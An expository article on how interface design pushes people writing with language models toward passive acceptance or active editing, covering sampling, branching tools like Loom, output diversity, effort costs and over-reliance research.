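# How Interface Design Makes Writing with Language Models Passive or Active

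## How people write with a language model, and what counts as passive or active use

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models, as do email programs that suggest text in grey ahead of the cursor. People use these tools to draft letters, essays, reports and fiction. Some ask for a finished page and send it off, while others write every sentence themselves and occasionally borrow a phrase. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software, want to know how much a tool's design pushes writers toward one approach or the other. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) uses the phrase "passive workflow" for relying almost wholly on the model's text, and links it to interfaces where generating text is easy and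 editing it is hard.

### How a model produces a continuation

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, show how a language model continues a text, using the words "so long and thanks for" as their example. Given those words, the model returns a list of candidates for the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word) with their probabilities: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, which gives a new list with 0.77 for "the" and 0.17 for "your". The software repeats this process until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

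Two runs of the whole process will probably produce different text. If those four words are the only candidates, the chance that both runs start with the same one is 0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08², or about 0.33. The runs therefore differ at the first word about two times in three, and they tend to drift further apart because every later draw depends on the earlier ones. But Reynolds and McDonell point out that a model sometimes puts more than 99% of the probability on a single token, and at such a point both runs will almost certainly pick the same token.

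A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, "all" rises from 44% to about 58% and "that" falls from 8% to about 2%. At τ = 2, they are roughly 35% and 15%. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that always taking the top token gives dull, repetitive text, and that a writer who asks for another version gets the same one again. It also explains that drawing from the full list produces passages that stop making sense, because each odd token is unlikely but there are so many that some get picked. Many tools therefore also remove the least likely tokens before drawing.

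A base model, which is trained only to predict text, continues whatever text it is given. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that received "Translate to French: The small dog" and produced "The small dog crossed the road." Further training on instructions and good responses turns a base model into an assistant that answers the user. The assistant still works by predicting text, so its reply is a continuation of the conversation.

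### What the writer can do next

Suppose a writer has typed: "The ferry was late again. Marta had stopped looking at the timetable." The model continues: "The man beside her offered her half of his orange. She took it, and they watched the fog come in."

The writer can accept this continuation as it stands. The paragraph then has four sentences, two of them hers, and she may or may not have read the other two carefully. She can also regenerate, which leaves her two sentences unchanged and produces another continuation, such as "A gull had stolen someone's sandwich, and the whole queue was taking sides."

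The writer is curating when she picks among the model's outputs or prunes them without changing the wording. Given the two versions, she might keep the gull and drop the orange, or keep the orange and cut the fog. Once she changes "She took it, and they watched the fog come in" to "She said no, and was sorry at once", she is rewriting. Rearranging also counts as rewriting. She could open with the man and his orange and put the late ferry afterwards, or combine the gull and the orange in one scene that the model never produced.

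Or she can ignore all of it and type "She bought a coffee she did not want." That sentence becomes part of the text the model continues next time, so writing unaided also steers the model's later output.

Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, reviewed 70 papers and categorized the human's role in a similar way. People guide the output with prompts or settings, select or rate it, edit a finished draft (post-editing), edit while the model keeps updating the draft, or write while the model makes suggestions. The ferry example leaves out guiding, which in practice means regenerating with an instruction such as "again, but make Marta angrier". The scheme also usefully records who starts. In post-editing, the model drafts, the person corrects, and the work ends there, whereas in writing with suggestions, the person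 starts and the model keeps responding.

### The main interfaces, by number of steps

Writers can do each of these acts in nearly every tool, though sometimes only by copying the text into another program. The tools differ in how much effort each act takes. The table shows the number of keystrokes, clicks and messages needed in typical designs, though individual products vary.

| Interface | Accept | Regenerate | Choose | Rewrite or rearrange | Write unaided |
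|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestion | One key | Type on until another appears | Usually only one on offer | Accept, then edit by hand | Keep typing |
| List of options | One tap | One tap to refresh | Read the list, one tap | Accept, then edit by hand | Keep typing |
| Branching tree | Continue from that branch | One command, which adds branches | Read several branches, open one | Edit inside a branch; joining two takes several operations | Type in a new branch |
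| Chat | Copy the reply out | One click or one message | Ask for several, copy one | Send an instruction and reread, or copy out and edit elsewhere | Open another document |
| Document beside a chat | Leave the text where it is | One message | Ask for versions in the chat | Edit in place, or send an instruction | Type in the document |
| Finished draft awaiting approval | One click | Only if the tool offers it | Rarely on offer | Edit in a text box, then approve | Delete the draft and start again |

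Inline suggestions reached a mass audience early. Lambert (2018), in *SUBJECT*, announced Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that proposes the rest of a sentence while the user types. According to Google's *Use Smart Compose and Smart Reply*, users accept a suggestion in Google Docs by pressing Tab or the right arrow, and on a phone they swipe. Ignoring a suggestion takes almost no effort, because it is short and the person is already in the middle of a sentence.

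Lehmann (2026), in *Functional Design of LLM-based Human-AI Interaction*, describes two phone prototypes that show how much the default matters. In one, the model lists several possible continuations, and its text enters the message only when the writer taps a phrase. In the other, the model writes continuously, word by word, and its text stays in the message unless the writer deletes or corrects it.

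A branching interface keeps every continuation and displays them as a tree. Reynolds and McDonell built one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Their tool can branch adaptively, drawing different tokens at a given point until their combined probability passes a threshold, so the tree forks only where several next words are plausible. Users who want to merge the best parts of two branches have to do it themselves.

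*Mapping the Design Space of Interactions in Human-AI Text Co-creation Tasks* (Ding and Chan, 2023) observed that ChatGPT used much the same technology as GPT-3, which people had mostly used as an autocomplete in a test page, and that the main change was the conversation. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months. Ding and Chan found that chatbots then offered only one of the five kinds of interaction in Cheng and colleagues' scheme, guiding the output. Ocampo, Bown and Grace, in *Beyond chat*, describe the shift as one from interacting through the writing to interacting about it. To change the orange in the earlier example to an apple in a chat window, the writer must either send a message and reread the whole reply, since other words may have changed too, or copy the text into a document and type "apple" there.

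Later products put an editable document next to the chat. In ChatGPT's Canvas, both the person and the model can change the text. Ocampo and colleagues note that, as of September 2024, only the model could do so in Artifacts, a similar panel in Anthropic's Claude. Even with a shared document, a single step can require the writer to check a lot of text. In Ocampo and colleagues' first prototype, the model had to return the entire text to make even a small change. In their second, it could change a single word and leave the rest alone.

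Like other writing tools, Gmail has moved from suggesting phrases to writing whole drafts. Google's *6 Gmail AI features to help save you time* describes "Help me write", which turns a prompt into an email and can pull in details from the earlier thread. Agents can do more than draft text. Jurafsky and Martin define an agent as a language model that can act by calling other programs, such as a search engine or a calendar. It repeatedly generates some reasoning, takes an action and adds the result to its text. Someone who asks an agent for a report may see nothing until the whole document is finished. Doctors and police officers likewise may see only a complete draft when software writes their replies or reports for sign-off. By then the model has determined the structure, emphasis and wording, and the easiest thing for the person to do is approve the draft.

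Editing effort is the time and work it takes to turn model text into what the writer wants. Counting steps doesn't fully measure it because the count leaves out reading and thinking. For example, a text box that opens with one click doesn't make a bad argument quicker to repair.

### Passive and active workflows

In a passive workflow, the user relies almost wholly on the model's outputs and adds little of their own. In an active workflow, the user also writes, rewrites and rearranges text, so the user and the model influence each other. These are two ends of a scale, and the same person may move along it within an afternoon. Passive use can be sensible, such as when someone reads a routine meeting reminder the model wrote, finds nothing wrong and sends it.

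Curation is hard to classify. Reynolds and McDonell count a text made by curation alone as passive, which fits the definition because the person contributes no words. But her choices still shape the text. A writer who picks one of eight continuations at ten successive points has selected one of 8¹⁰ possible paths, which is more than a billion. Whether that makes her an author or a demanding reader depends on how different the options were and why she picked the ones she did, neither of which can be measured by counting the words she wrote.

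Two further terms, sense of control and ownership, describe feelings. Sense of control is the user's impression of directing the text, which is what Lehmann means by "control". It can differ from the user's actual influence. For example, a writer who approves every phrase may feel in charge of a text whose every word came from the model. Ownership is the feeling that the finished text is one's own. People can have control without feeling ownership, as when a manager directs a speechwriter closely but still feels that the speech belongs to somebody else.

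### When reliance becomes over-reliance

Unlike the other terms, over-reliance implies a judgement. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is commonly defined as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. The paper treats over-reliance as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. For writing, it works better to define over-reliance slightly more widely, as keeping model output that the user would have rejected or changed after adequate checking.

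This test is easy to apply when a draft contains an error. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a brief containing six court cases that a language model had made up. A search would have exposed them, and no lawyer would knowingly have left them in. A researcher can run the same test by planting a wrong date in a draft and counting how many people let it through. Studies of advice also measure how far people move toward a machine's estimate. Someone who guesses 100, hears the machine's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, and a researcher who knows the true figure can tell whether that was too far.

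Checking is harder to define for an opinion essay. Suppose a model's draft argues that a city should charge for downtown parking, and the writer, who had no firm view, finds the argument decent and hands it in. The draft has no wrong date for her to catch, and she has no first guess to compare it with. It may have persuaded her, as a newspaper column might have, but she might have reached the opposite conclusion after an hour of her own thought. The definition still makes sense, but "adequate checking" now means thinking the question through, and nobody can observe what she would have decided. A story is harder still, because an invented detail like the man with the orange cannot be incorrect.

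Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, distinguish adoption from over-reliance. Adoption means including model output in the final text, which they can measure. They use over-reliance only for cases where someone has shown harm. They list three circumstances in which adoption becomes a worry, without claiming the list is complete: the writer does not realise how much the model shaped the text, adoption defeats the purpose of the task (as in an exam meant to draw out original reasoning), or the text misstates what the writer thinks. All three could apply to the parking essay, but a reader couldn't tell from the essay alone whether they do. Someone would have to question the writer, look at the assignment, or find out her opinion before she saw the draft.

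Ibrahim and colleagues instead propose judging by outcomes, so that a user over-relies if they rely on the model and fail to get the result they wanted. This works well enough for the lawyers, but less well for a student who wanted to finish her essay by six o'clock and did, without ever reading it. Her teacher wanted something else from the exercise, so the outcome test can't be applied until somebody decides whose aim counts.

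## The original claim and the testimony of early users

Reynolds and McDonell claimed that writers become passive when text is easy to generate but hard to edit. The claim appears in section 4.5 of a short paper they wrote for a workshop in April 2021, after several months of building and testing branching interfaces for GPT-3. Editing can be hard because it is difficult to change the wording or to rearrange the tree of passages, which determines which passage follows from which.

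They reasoned that GPT-3 wrote well enough for a user to get a coherent story just by picking continuations, but that people were still better than the model at editing and at rearranging the tree. So if a tool makes editing and rearranging awkward, users can skip them and still get a readable story, but they leave out the work that people do better than the model.

The evidence for this is thin. Five people tested the prototypes and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Three of them described a creative freedom they had not imagined before. Reynolds and McDonell also found that design flaws could easily damage users' feeling of ownership. But they don't say how many testers became passive or compare a version that had easy editing with one that lacked it. The claim is only a reasonable hypothesis, based on what two designers noticed about their own tool.

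They didn't think passive use was always bad. It can be fun, like playing a text adventure game, and it is a quick way to explore what would happen if some event in a story had gone differently. They just wanted a writing tool to support active work as well, and proposed several features to encourage it:

- Easy ways to edit text, move it around and reattach branches.
- Floating notes, which are text files that don't belong to any one point in the tree. Testers had often kept a separate file open so that they could paste in outputs they liked.
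- Branches that rejoin. Generating text only ever splits a story, so two branches can lead to the same outcome only if the user arranges it. The prototype also allowed loops, which suited plots about time travel.
- Control over the model's memory. GPT-3 could read only a limited stretch of text, so the user needs some say over which earlier events it sees.
- Tools that influence the story indirectly, such as a command that describes an object through the senses or suggests a twist ending.
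- Modes that ask the user to assemble the final story by hand, for instance by keeping exploratory branches separate from an official one.

Most of these features make active work easier. Rejoining branches and the official version also require it, because they are useful only if the user does some arranging. Reynolds and McDonell had already built the notes and the rejoining branches, but they don't report whether anyone wrote more as a result.

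The prototypes developed into Loom, an open-source program. Socketteer's documentation, *loom*, shows that many of the editing functions were built. One key generates new branches, and a two-key shortcut merges a passage with the one before it or attaches it to a different parent. Users can also click on a single token and replace it with another from the model's alternatives. Reshaping the tree now takes about as few keystrokes as generating text, but combining two rival versions of a scene still means reading both and writing sentences that make them fit together.

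### Janus's method

The most detailed account of working this way is in *Cyborgism*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong by Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous researcher called janus. The post proposes that AI safety researchers use base models to extend their own thinking while keeping control of the direction, and janus describes their own practice in an appendix. This account does not independently confirm the 2021 paper. According to *Language models are multiverse generators*, janus also wrote the blog post that introduced Loom and the paper's central comparison between language models and branching universes.

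Janus started in the summer of 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3. The first continuation was usually much worse than what the model could produce with some luck, so janus kept pressing "retry" and waiting 15 seconds each time. Often several continuations seemed worth following, but the game kept only one thread. Janus saved the others in linked documents, then in a diagramming app. Before Loom, janus also built a web app that showed up to a dozen continuations side by side and made the whole text editable as one document.

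Janus repeatedly generates a batch of continuations, picks one, and continues from it. Batches average fewer than five continuations but can go above 100, depending on how soon a good enough one turns up. Janus then chooses where to branch again, usually within a paragraph. Sometimes janus types half a sentence or a single word to steer the text, but usually writes very little, partly because the model can keep up styles that janus finds hard to write in. The largest tree came to about 10,000 pages and its longest branch to about 300, so any single version of the story leaves out at least 97% of the text.

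Janus calls this "manual iterative rejection sampling". In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing at random and discarding every draw that fails a test. Suppose 5% of the continuations of the ferry story would have Marta refuse the orange. The chance that at least one continuation in a batch of N does so is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is about 23% for five continuations, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. Once the writer keeps a refusal, later continuations will tend to portray Marta as someone who refuses things, so small choices can add up over a long story.

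### Is choosing a way of steering?

Janus calls choosing among continuations steering, whereas Reynolds and McDonell would count it as passive. In janus's view, choosing can influence anything that varies between continuations, including accuracy, style and plot, and each choice adds some information, such as three bits when picking one of eight equally likely options.

In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. The passive user in the 2021 paper also leaves the shape of the tree to the software, while janus decides where to branch, how many continuations to read and when to reject them all. Those decisions take judgement, and two people with different tastes would presumably end up with different stories. But a writer can choose only from what the model generates. If she wants the man with the orange to turn out to be Marta's old teacher, and the model would produce that once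 in 10,000 tries, it makes more sense to type it herself.

One of janus's own stories shows how much choosing among branches can influence a text. During a fight scene, a character began explaining a "Loom Space" from which people weave reality. Janus branched the story and had another character ask about it, and a later branch produced an operating manual for a tool much like the one janus had been trying to design. Janus was convinced this could not have happened without their selections. But janus had not chosen or expected a manual, only some kind of revelation related to the problem. Most people would credit a novelist, not the editor, for a manual written from a hint that vague.

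*Cyborgism* makes a stronger claim, that only the human steers such a system. It argues that a base model predicts text without preferring any particular outcome, so any purpose the text has must come from the person. Several readers objected in the comments. One wrote that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls a system they have become part of, and someone replying agreed that the whole plan depended on answering this. Another reader liked the proposal but thought the claim was false as stated, because the model also influences what happens between one human choice and the next. The post concedes that much of its evidence is anecdotal, and that people might build such a system without noticing that the human had stopped being the source of its goals.

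Another reader, who had tried something similar, described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, and being hurt by things that characters said. Janus knew the feeling and had even designed interfaces to encourage this immersion, but replied that seeing several continuations at once weakens it, because each one then looks like an arbitrary pick from many. Janus still found some of the text affecting. The weaker immersion is a plausible advantage of branching over a single chat reply, but Janus offered no evidence for it beyond their own experience.

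Readers can also judge a finished product. The base model code-davinci-002 wrote the essay *language ex machina* from little more than a heading, while a person curated the text on Loom and made occasional small edits. According to the introduction, not all of the essay is true and most of its links lead nowhere. In the comments, one reader complained that a quotation from Heidegger appeared to be fake and called the text foggy, while another thought that people who routinely dismiss unclear writing are not reading well. The complaint about the quotation illustrates a limit of curation. A curator can cut a fake quotation or knowingly keep it, but replacing it with a real one requires looking it up and rewriting the passage.

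### Four novelists and two interfaces

In an earlier study from outside this circle, *How Novelists Use Generative Language Models* (2020), Calderwood, Qiu and colleagues watched four published novelists use GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in individual sessions of about an hour. One interface, Talk to Transformer, added a passage roughly as long as the writer's own text. The writer could not edit the passage, only replace it by pressing the button again. The other, Write With Transformer, offered three short suggestions, usually of one to ten words, when the writer pressed Tab, and inserted the chosen one as editable text.

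The novelists tried both tools, wrote the best new piece they could, and worked on a problem in something they were already writing. For the new piece, all four chose the tool with short, editable suggestions. This fits the idea that writers value being able to change the model's text, but the tools also differed in the length and number of their suggestions. The novelists mostly explained their choice by saying that the longer passages were random and that they lacked control over them. The study measured preference, so it can't show whether the uneditable tool made anyone more passive.

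The model influenced the story even though its suggestions were easy to edit. All four writers at some point let it introduce characters or plot devices they had not planned, and they did this more readily when they had no fixed idea of the piece. In a final task, they had to use a suggestion at least every other sentence, and several let the model begin a sentence so that they could steer the story back before the sentence ended. A quarter of all requests were for another suggestion at a point in the text where the writer had already asked for one.

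One novelist rejected more suggestions than the others, yet was the most positive about how they helped him work out what he wanted to write. He compared it to flipping a coin and realising, while it is in the air, which side you are hoping for. His final text might contain hardly any of the model's words and still have been shaped by its suggestions. Janus's texts, by contrast, have few human words but, if janus is right, a lot of human direction.

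### Curation with assistant-tuned models

Janus used base models almost exclusively, because choosing works only if the continuations differ. Most people now write with tuned assistants, whose outputs vary less. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this loss in Olmo 3, whose developers released copies from every stage of its training. They generated 16 stories for each prompt and calculated how many distinct stories these amounted to, on a scale from 1 (all the same in meaning) to 16 (all unrelated). The base model scored 6.9 and the tuned versions about 2.6. However, another language model judged the tuned versions' stories better in over 97% of comparisons with the base model's.

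Wording became more varied after tuning, so a writer who regenerates 16 times may see 16 passages that look different but tell only two or three stories. That is fine for someone who wants one good passage, but it gives a writer who wants to steer the story much less to choose from. The experiment used a small model and a fairly low temperature of 0.6, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other tools.

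Going back to a base model may not fully solve this. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tuned a base model on examples to which they had added odd metaphors, such as one comparing time to a sandwich. When they then asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of its answers. The model picked up an odd metaphor only after the examples included five to seven copies of it. They also found that base models give similarly uniform answers under certain prompts, and concluded that tuning mostly brings out preferences the model already had. Janus's long, strange fictional prompts may therefore have mattered as well as the choice of model.

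Researchers disagree about how uniform the leading models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that its measure exaggerates the problem. The earlier paper counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score was above 0.8, as 61% of pairs did in one of its tests. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also score above 0.8, because they answer the same prompt. Some convergence remains after this correction. Across 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 85% of the answers that gave a single metaphor for time used a river. A writer who drew five answers at random from that pool would get only rivers about 45% of the time.

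Unusual outputs still exist, but they are uncommon. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 tuned models and found that every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems. The models also had large vocabularies that they seldom used. A curator can find poems that draw on them, but only by reading many typical poems first.

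Changing the request is often a quicker way to get different ideas than regenerating. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 26 of the 37 things that models compared time to appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers in one request did about as well as verbalized sampling, a prompting technique designed to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. This made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) studies chatbot users who explore versions of a story by repeatedly editing their prompt. These users still curate, but they also have to put into words what they want changed, which janus could often avoid.

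Newer branching tools support tuned models, and some can also choose branches for the user. *textile*, deepfates's documentation for a Loom-like program, describes connecting to models such as Claude and GPT-4 and generating three branches at a time. An "auto-loom" setting has the model generate branches, choose which one to continue, and repeat this up to 25 times. *Narrative Studio* (2025) similarly combines a story tree with an automated search for promising branches. With such a setting on, the screen may look just like janus's while the person does none of the selecting. A branching interface therefore doesn't guarantee an active workflow, even by janus's generous definition.

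### What a few enthusiasts can establish

If janus's account is accurate, a person can produce hundreds of pages with very little typing and feel in control throughout, but one person's testimony is poor evidence of how often this happens. Janus spent hours a day with GPT-3 for about six months and built their own software for it, and few people have done the same. A version of *Loom* for the note-taking program Obsidian has had about 6,300 downloads since May 2023.

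Testimony also can't settle what makes people passive. Janus could edit the whole text and still wrote little, partly because the model was better at certain styles. That suggests people may leave model text alone because they like it, even when changing it would be easy. The five testers in 2021 may have had the same reason, or may have enjoyed treating the tool as a game. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give similar writers the same model and vary only how hard its text is to edit. A different test is needed to find out whether curators really steer the text. Several curators would start from the same prompt with different aims, and strangers would try to match each finished text to its aim.

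## Why the costs of generating, reading and editing should change behaviour

Reynolds and McDonell's claim is about effort, so it helps to work out which way of producing a paragraph takes the least time. Suppose a writer needs one acceptable paragraph. The numbers below are illustrative. The software generates a draft in 1 second, she reads it in 8, and half of all drafts meet her standard. Fixing a draft takes her 40 seconds, and writing the paragraph herself takes 60.

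If she regenerates until a draft passes, she needs two drafts on average (1 ÷ 0.5), which take 18 seconds at 9 seconds each. Editing the first draft whether or not it passes takes 1 + 8 + 40 = 49 seconds. Editing it only if it fails takes 9 + 0.5 × 40 = 29 seconds on average.

| Average seconds per paragraph | Regenerate until one passes | Always edit the first draft | Edit the first draft only if it fails | Write unaided |
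|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 18 | 49 | 29 | 60 |
| Editing takes 5 seconds | 18 | 14 | 11.5 | 60 |
| Editing takes 5 seconds and 90% of drafts pass | 10 | 14 | 9.5 | 60 |
| Starting numbers, but generating takes 60 seconds | 136 | 108 | 88 | 60 |

With the starting numbers, regenerating is much faster than editing, so the writer never changes a word. If an edit takes only 5 seconds, always editing takes 14 seconds and is faster than regenerating. The same writer with the same language model would then start editing just because it had become quicker, as the 2021 claim implies.

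In the third row, editing is still quick, but her standard has fallen, so 90% of drafts pass. Regenerating takes 10 seconds, which is faster than editing every draft. Editing only the failures is slightly faster again, but she would do it for only one paragraph in ten. Either way, she leaves most paragraphs as the model wrote them, however convenient the editing tools are. The times would be the same if the drafts had improved and her standard had not changed, but then she would have good reason to leave them alone.

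More generally, editing a failed draft makes sense only if it takes less time than regenerating until one passes. Regenerating takes (1 + 8)/p seconds on average, where p is the share of drafts that pass. For a fussy writer who accepts only one draft in ten, that is 90 seconds, so she would edit even at 40 seconds a paragraph. The formula assumes that each new draft has the same chance of passing, regardless of which drafts failed before it. But tuned assistants often retell the same two or three stories, so if she dislikes the story, the next draft will probably fail too.

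Once generating a draft takes only a second, reading takes most of the time. Instant generation would save her only 2 of the 18 seconds. Skimming each draft in 2 seconds would cut the total to 6, but she would miss some faults.

Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, uses similar arithmetic to reach a more hopeful conclusion. An author with 40 hours to improve an argument can examine five versions if each takes 7 hours to draft and 1 to check. If a language model cuts drafting to an hour, she can examine 20 and keep the best. Even if drafting took no time, she could check only 40. Fourie's author uses all her hours, while the writer in the table stops at the first passable draft. Faster generation therefore leads people either to examine more versions or to finish sooner, depending on what they want from the task.

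### What the seconds leave out

The biggest omission is the later work caused by an error that nobody notices. If one paragraph in 50 contains a mistake that takes an hour to fix, the expected correction time is 72 seconds per paragraph, longer than it would take to write the paragraph unaided. But that hour comes later, and somebody else may have to do the work, so it probably has little influence on whether the writer reads carefully.

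The table also omits learning. Fourie reports an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which almost a thousand secondary-school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Unrestricted access raised scores by 48%, but once students lost it, they scored 17% below those who had never had it. A version that gave guided help and withheld direct answers largely avoided this loss. The experiment tested mathematics rather than writing, but it shows that saving effort during practice can reduce people's later ability.

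Some people also enjoy writing or take pride in it, so they don't see time spent on a sentence as simply lost. Fourie cites four experiments with 3,562 participants in which working with a language model improved performance but left people more bored and less motivated when they went back to unassisted work. If that is typical, using the tool may make writing unaided feel like more of a burden.

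### Do people weigh effort this way?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's reliance on AI depends on the effort and benefits of checking its answers. Earlier experiments had found that people accept wrong AI answers about as often with explanations as without them. Researchers usually attributed this to bias or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people didn't bother to check the explanations in those experiments because doing so took about as much effort as the task itself.

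Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. Over-reliance was the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

Among people who saw only the suggestion, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the path made no detectable difference on easy or medium mazes but reduced over-reliance on the hardest, where solving the maze alone took the most work. When the researchers gave the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow, people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and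 none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These experiments are good evidence that people check more when checking is easy or worthwhile. However, a maze has one right answer, and anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Nothing similar marks a weak argument in a fluent paragraph, and a writer may not know how much work it would take to find the weakness.

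Later studies suggest that making a check quicker isn't enough. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether an AI had extracted the right information from a document, with access to the full source text, retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. The explanations allowed quick judgements but increased misplaced trust and made people less likely to detect errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while links to sources were associated with less over-reliance. Readers can compare an answer with its source, but a language model's explanation is more text that might be wrong. In the table's terms, explanations may shorten reading but raise the share of bad drafts that pass.

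### Why a finished draft is hard to reject

A finished draft saves time, but it also changes what happens if the writer does nothing. Fourie argues that the writer is then left with a plausible text instead of a blank page, and that this text becomes the default, the option that stands unless someone replaces it. As evidence that defaults can be powerful, Fourie cites Madrian and Shea's 2001 finding that automatically enrolling employees in retirement plans raised participation by tens of percentage points. A later review of 58 studies found that defaults shifted choices by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on average, though less when people had strong preferences. A draft should therefore sway a writer less if she already knows what she thinks about downtown parking than if she has no view yet.

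People also tend to stop at an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Herbert Simon described this in 1955, and psychologists now call it satisficing. Fourie adds that people tend to give more weight to effort now than to benefits later. Someone who values later benefits at half their full worth will work another minute only if they expect at least two minutes' worth of improvement. But stopping early can also be reasonable, because a good draft that took no effort gives even a perfectly patient writer less reason to continue. A researcher therefore can't infer over-reliance just because someone accepts the first version.

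Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output over one's own checking, would make the writer read a draft less carefully. Fourie suggests that people may check less closely when they oversee a usually reliable system than when they produce the answer themselves. This can be reasonable, because if the last 30 drafts were fine, the next probably is too, and a close reading will usually find nothing. But a writer with this habit will read the one draft that has a serious fault no more carefully than the rest. When Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made people think about an AI recommendation before accepting it, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues.

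Fluent prose may weaken checking further. Readers often slow down at a clumsy sentence, and language models write few of them. Fourie notes that the main error may be a premise that the text never marks as uncertain. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies to argue that large amounts of quickly generated text make checking more laborious and lead users to mistake fluency or length for accuracy. The closest experimental support in Fourie's review comes from spoken advice. Graeber, Roth and Schesch collected more than 6,900 spoken explanations of financial choices and found that listeners were more likely to copy a choice when the explanation used richer language, even when the arguments were about the same. This shows that style can influence people separately from content, but not that they checked less.

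All four mechanisms would lead people to keep more model text, so observing that they keep it can't show which one is responsible. Fourie acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the default effect or the early stopping on scholars writing papers.

### How much a choice contributes

In information theory, one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and picking one of N options supplies at most log₂ N bits. This is why janus counted three bits for picking one of eight continuations. Picking one of eight drafts for each of 20 paragraphs supplies at most 60 bits.

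To compare this with typing, we need to know how much information a typed character carries. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked people to guess a text one letter at a time. In one passage they guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly at the first attempt. A character that is easy to guess carries little information, and Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter once the reader has seen the previous hundred or so. A writer therefore supplies about sixty bits by typing this 60-character sentence: "Marta took the orange, and they did not speak until Tuesday."

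The conversion from bits to characters is rough. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives Shannon's range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter and lists a later estimate of 1.77, so 60 bits could correspond to 34 to 100 characters. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model and also got about one bit. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the figure keeps falling as the model gets more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. Characters typed late in a long document may therefore carry less than one bit each.

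Even so, if the 20 paragraphs average 400 characters, someone who writes them unaided supplies roughly 8,000 bits, while someone who only chooses among drafts supplies less than 1% of that. Choosing isn't necessarily faster either. By the table's figures, generating and reading eight drafts takes 72 seconds per paragraph, while writing one takes 60.

Even the 60 bits are a maximum, because choices are partly predictable. If nearly everyone would have picked the same draft, picking it gives little information about the writer. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern applied the same accounting to a carefully made AI illustration. Five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images added less than 20 bits, and the prompt added less than 20 more. The whole process, including editing and the ratings used to tune the tool to Gwern's taste, came to under 65 bits. Gwern estimated that this was about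 six times the information in a typical blog illustration, for perhaps 100 times the effort.

Choosing among drafts also can't move the text far from what the model tends to write. If a plot twist has a 1% chance of appearing in any one draft, a writer who reads eight drafts and always picks the twist when it appears will get it less than 8% of the time. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit for always picking the highest-ranked of n independent drafts. It measures the gap between the selected texts and the model's ordinary output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gap is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n in natural units, which is about 1.7 bits for eight drafts, or about 35 bits over 20 paragraphs chosen this way.

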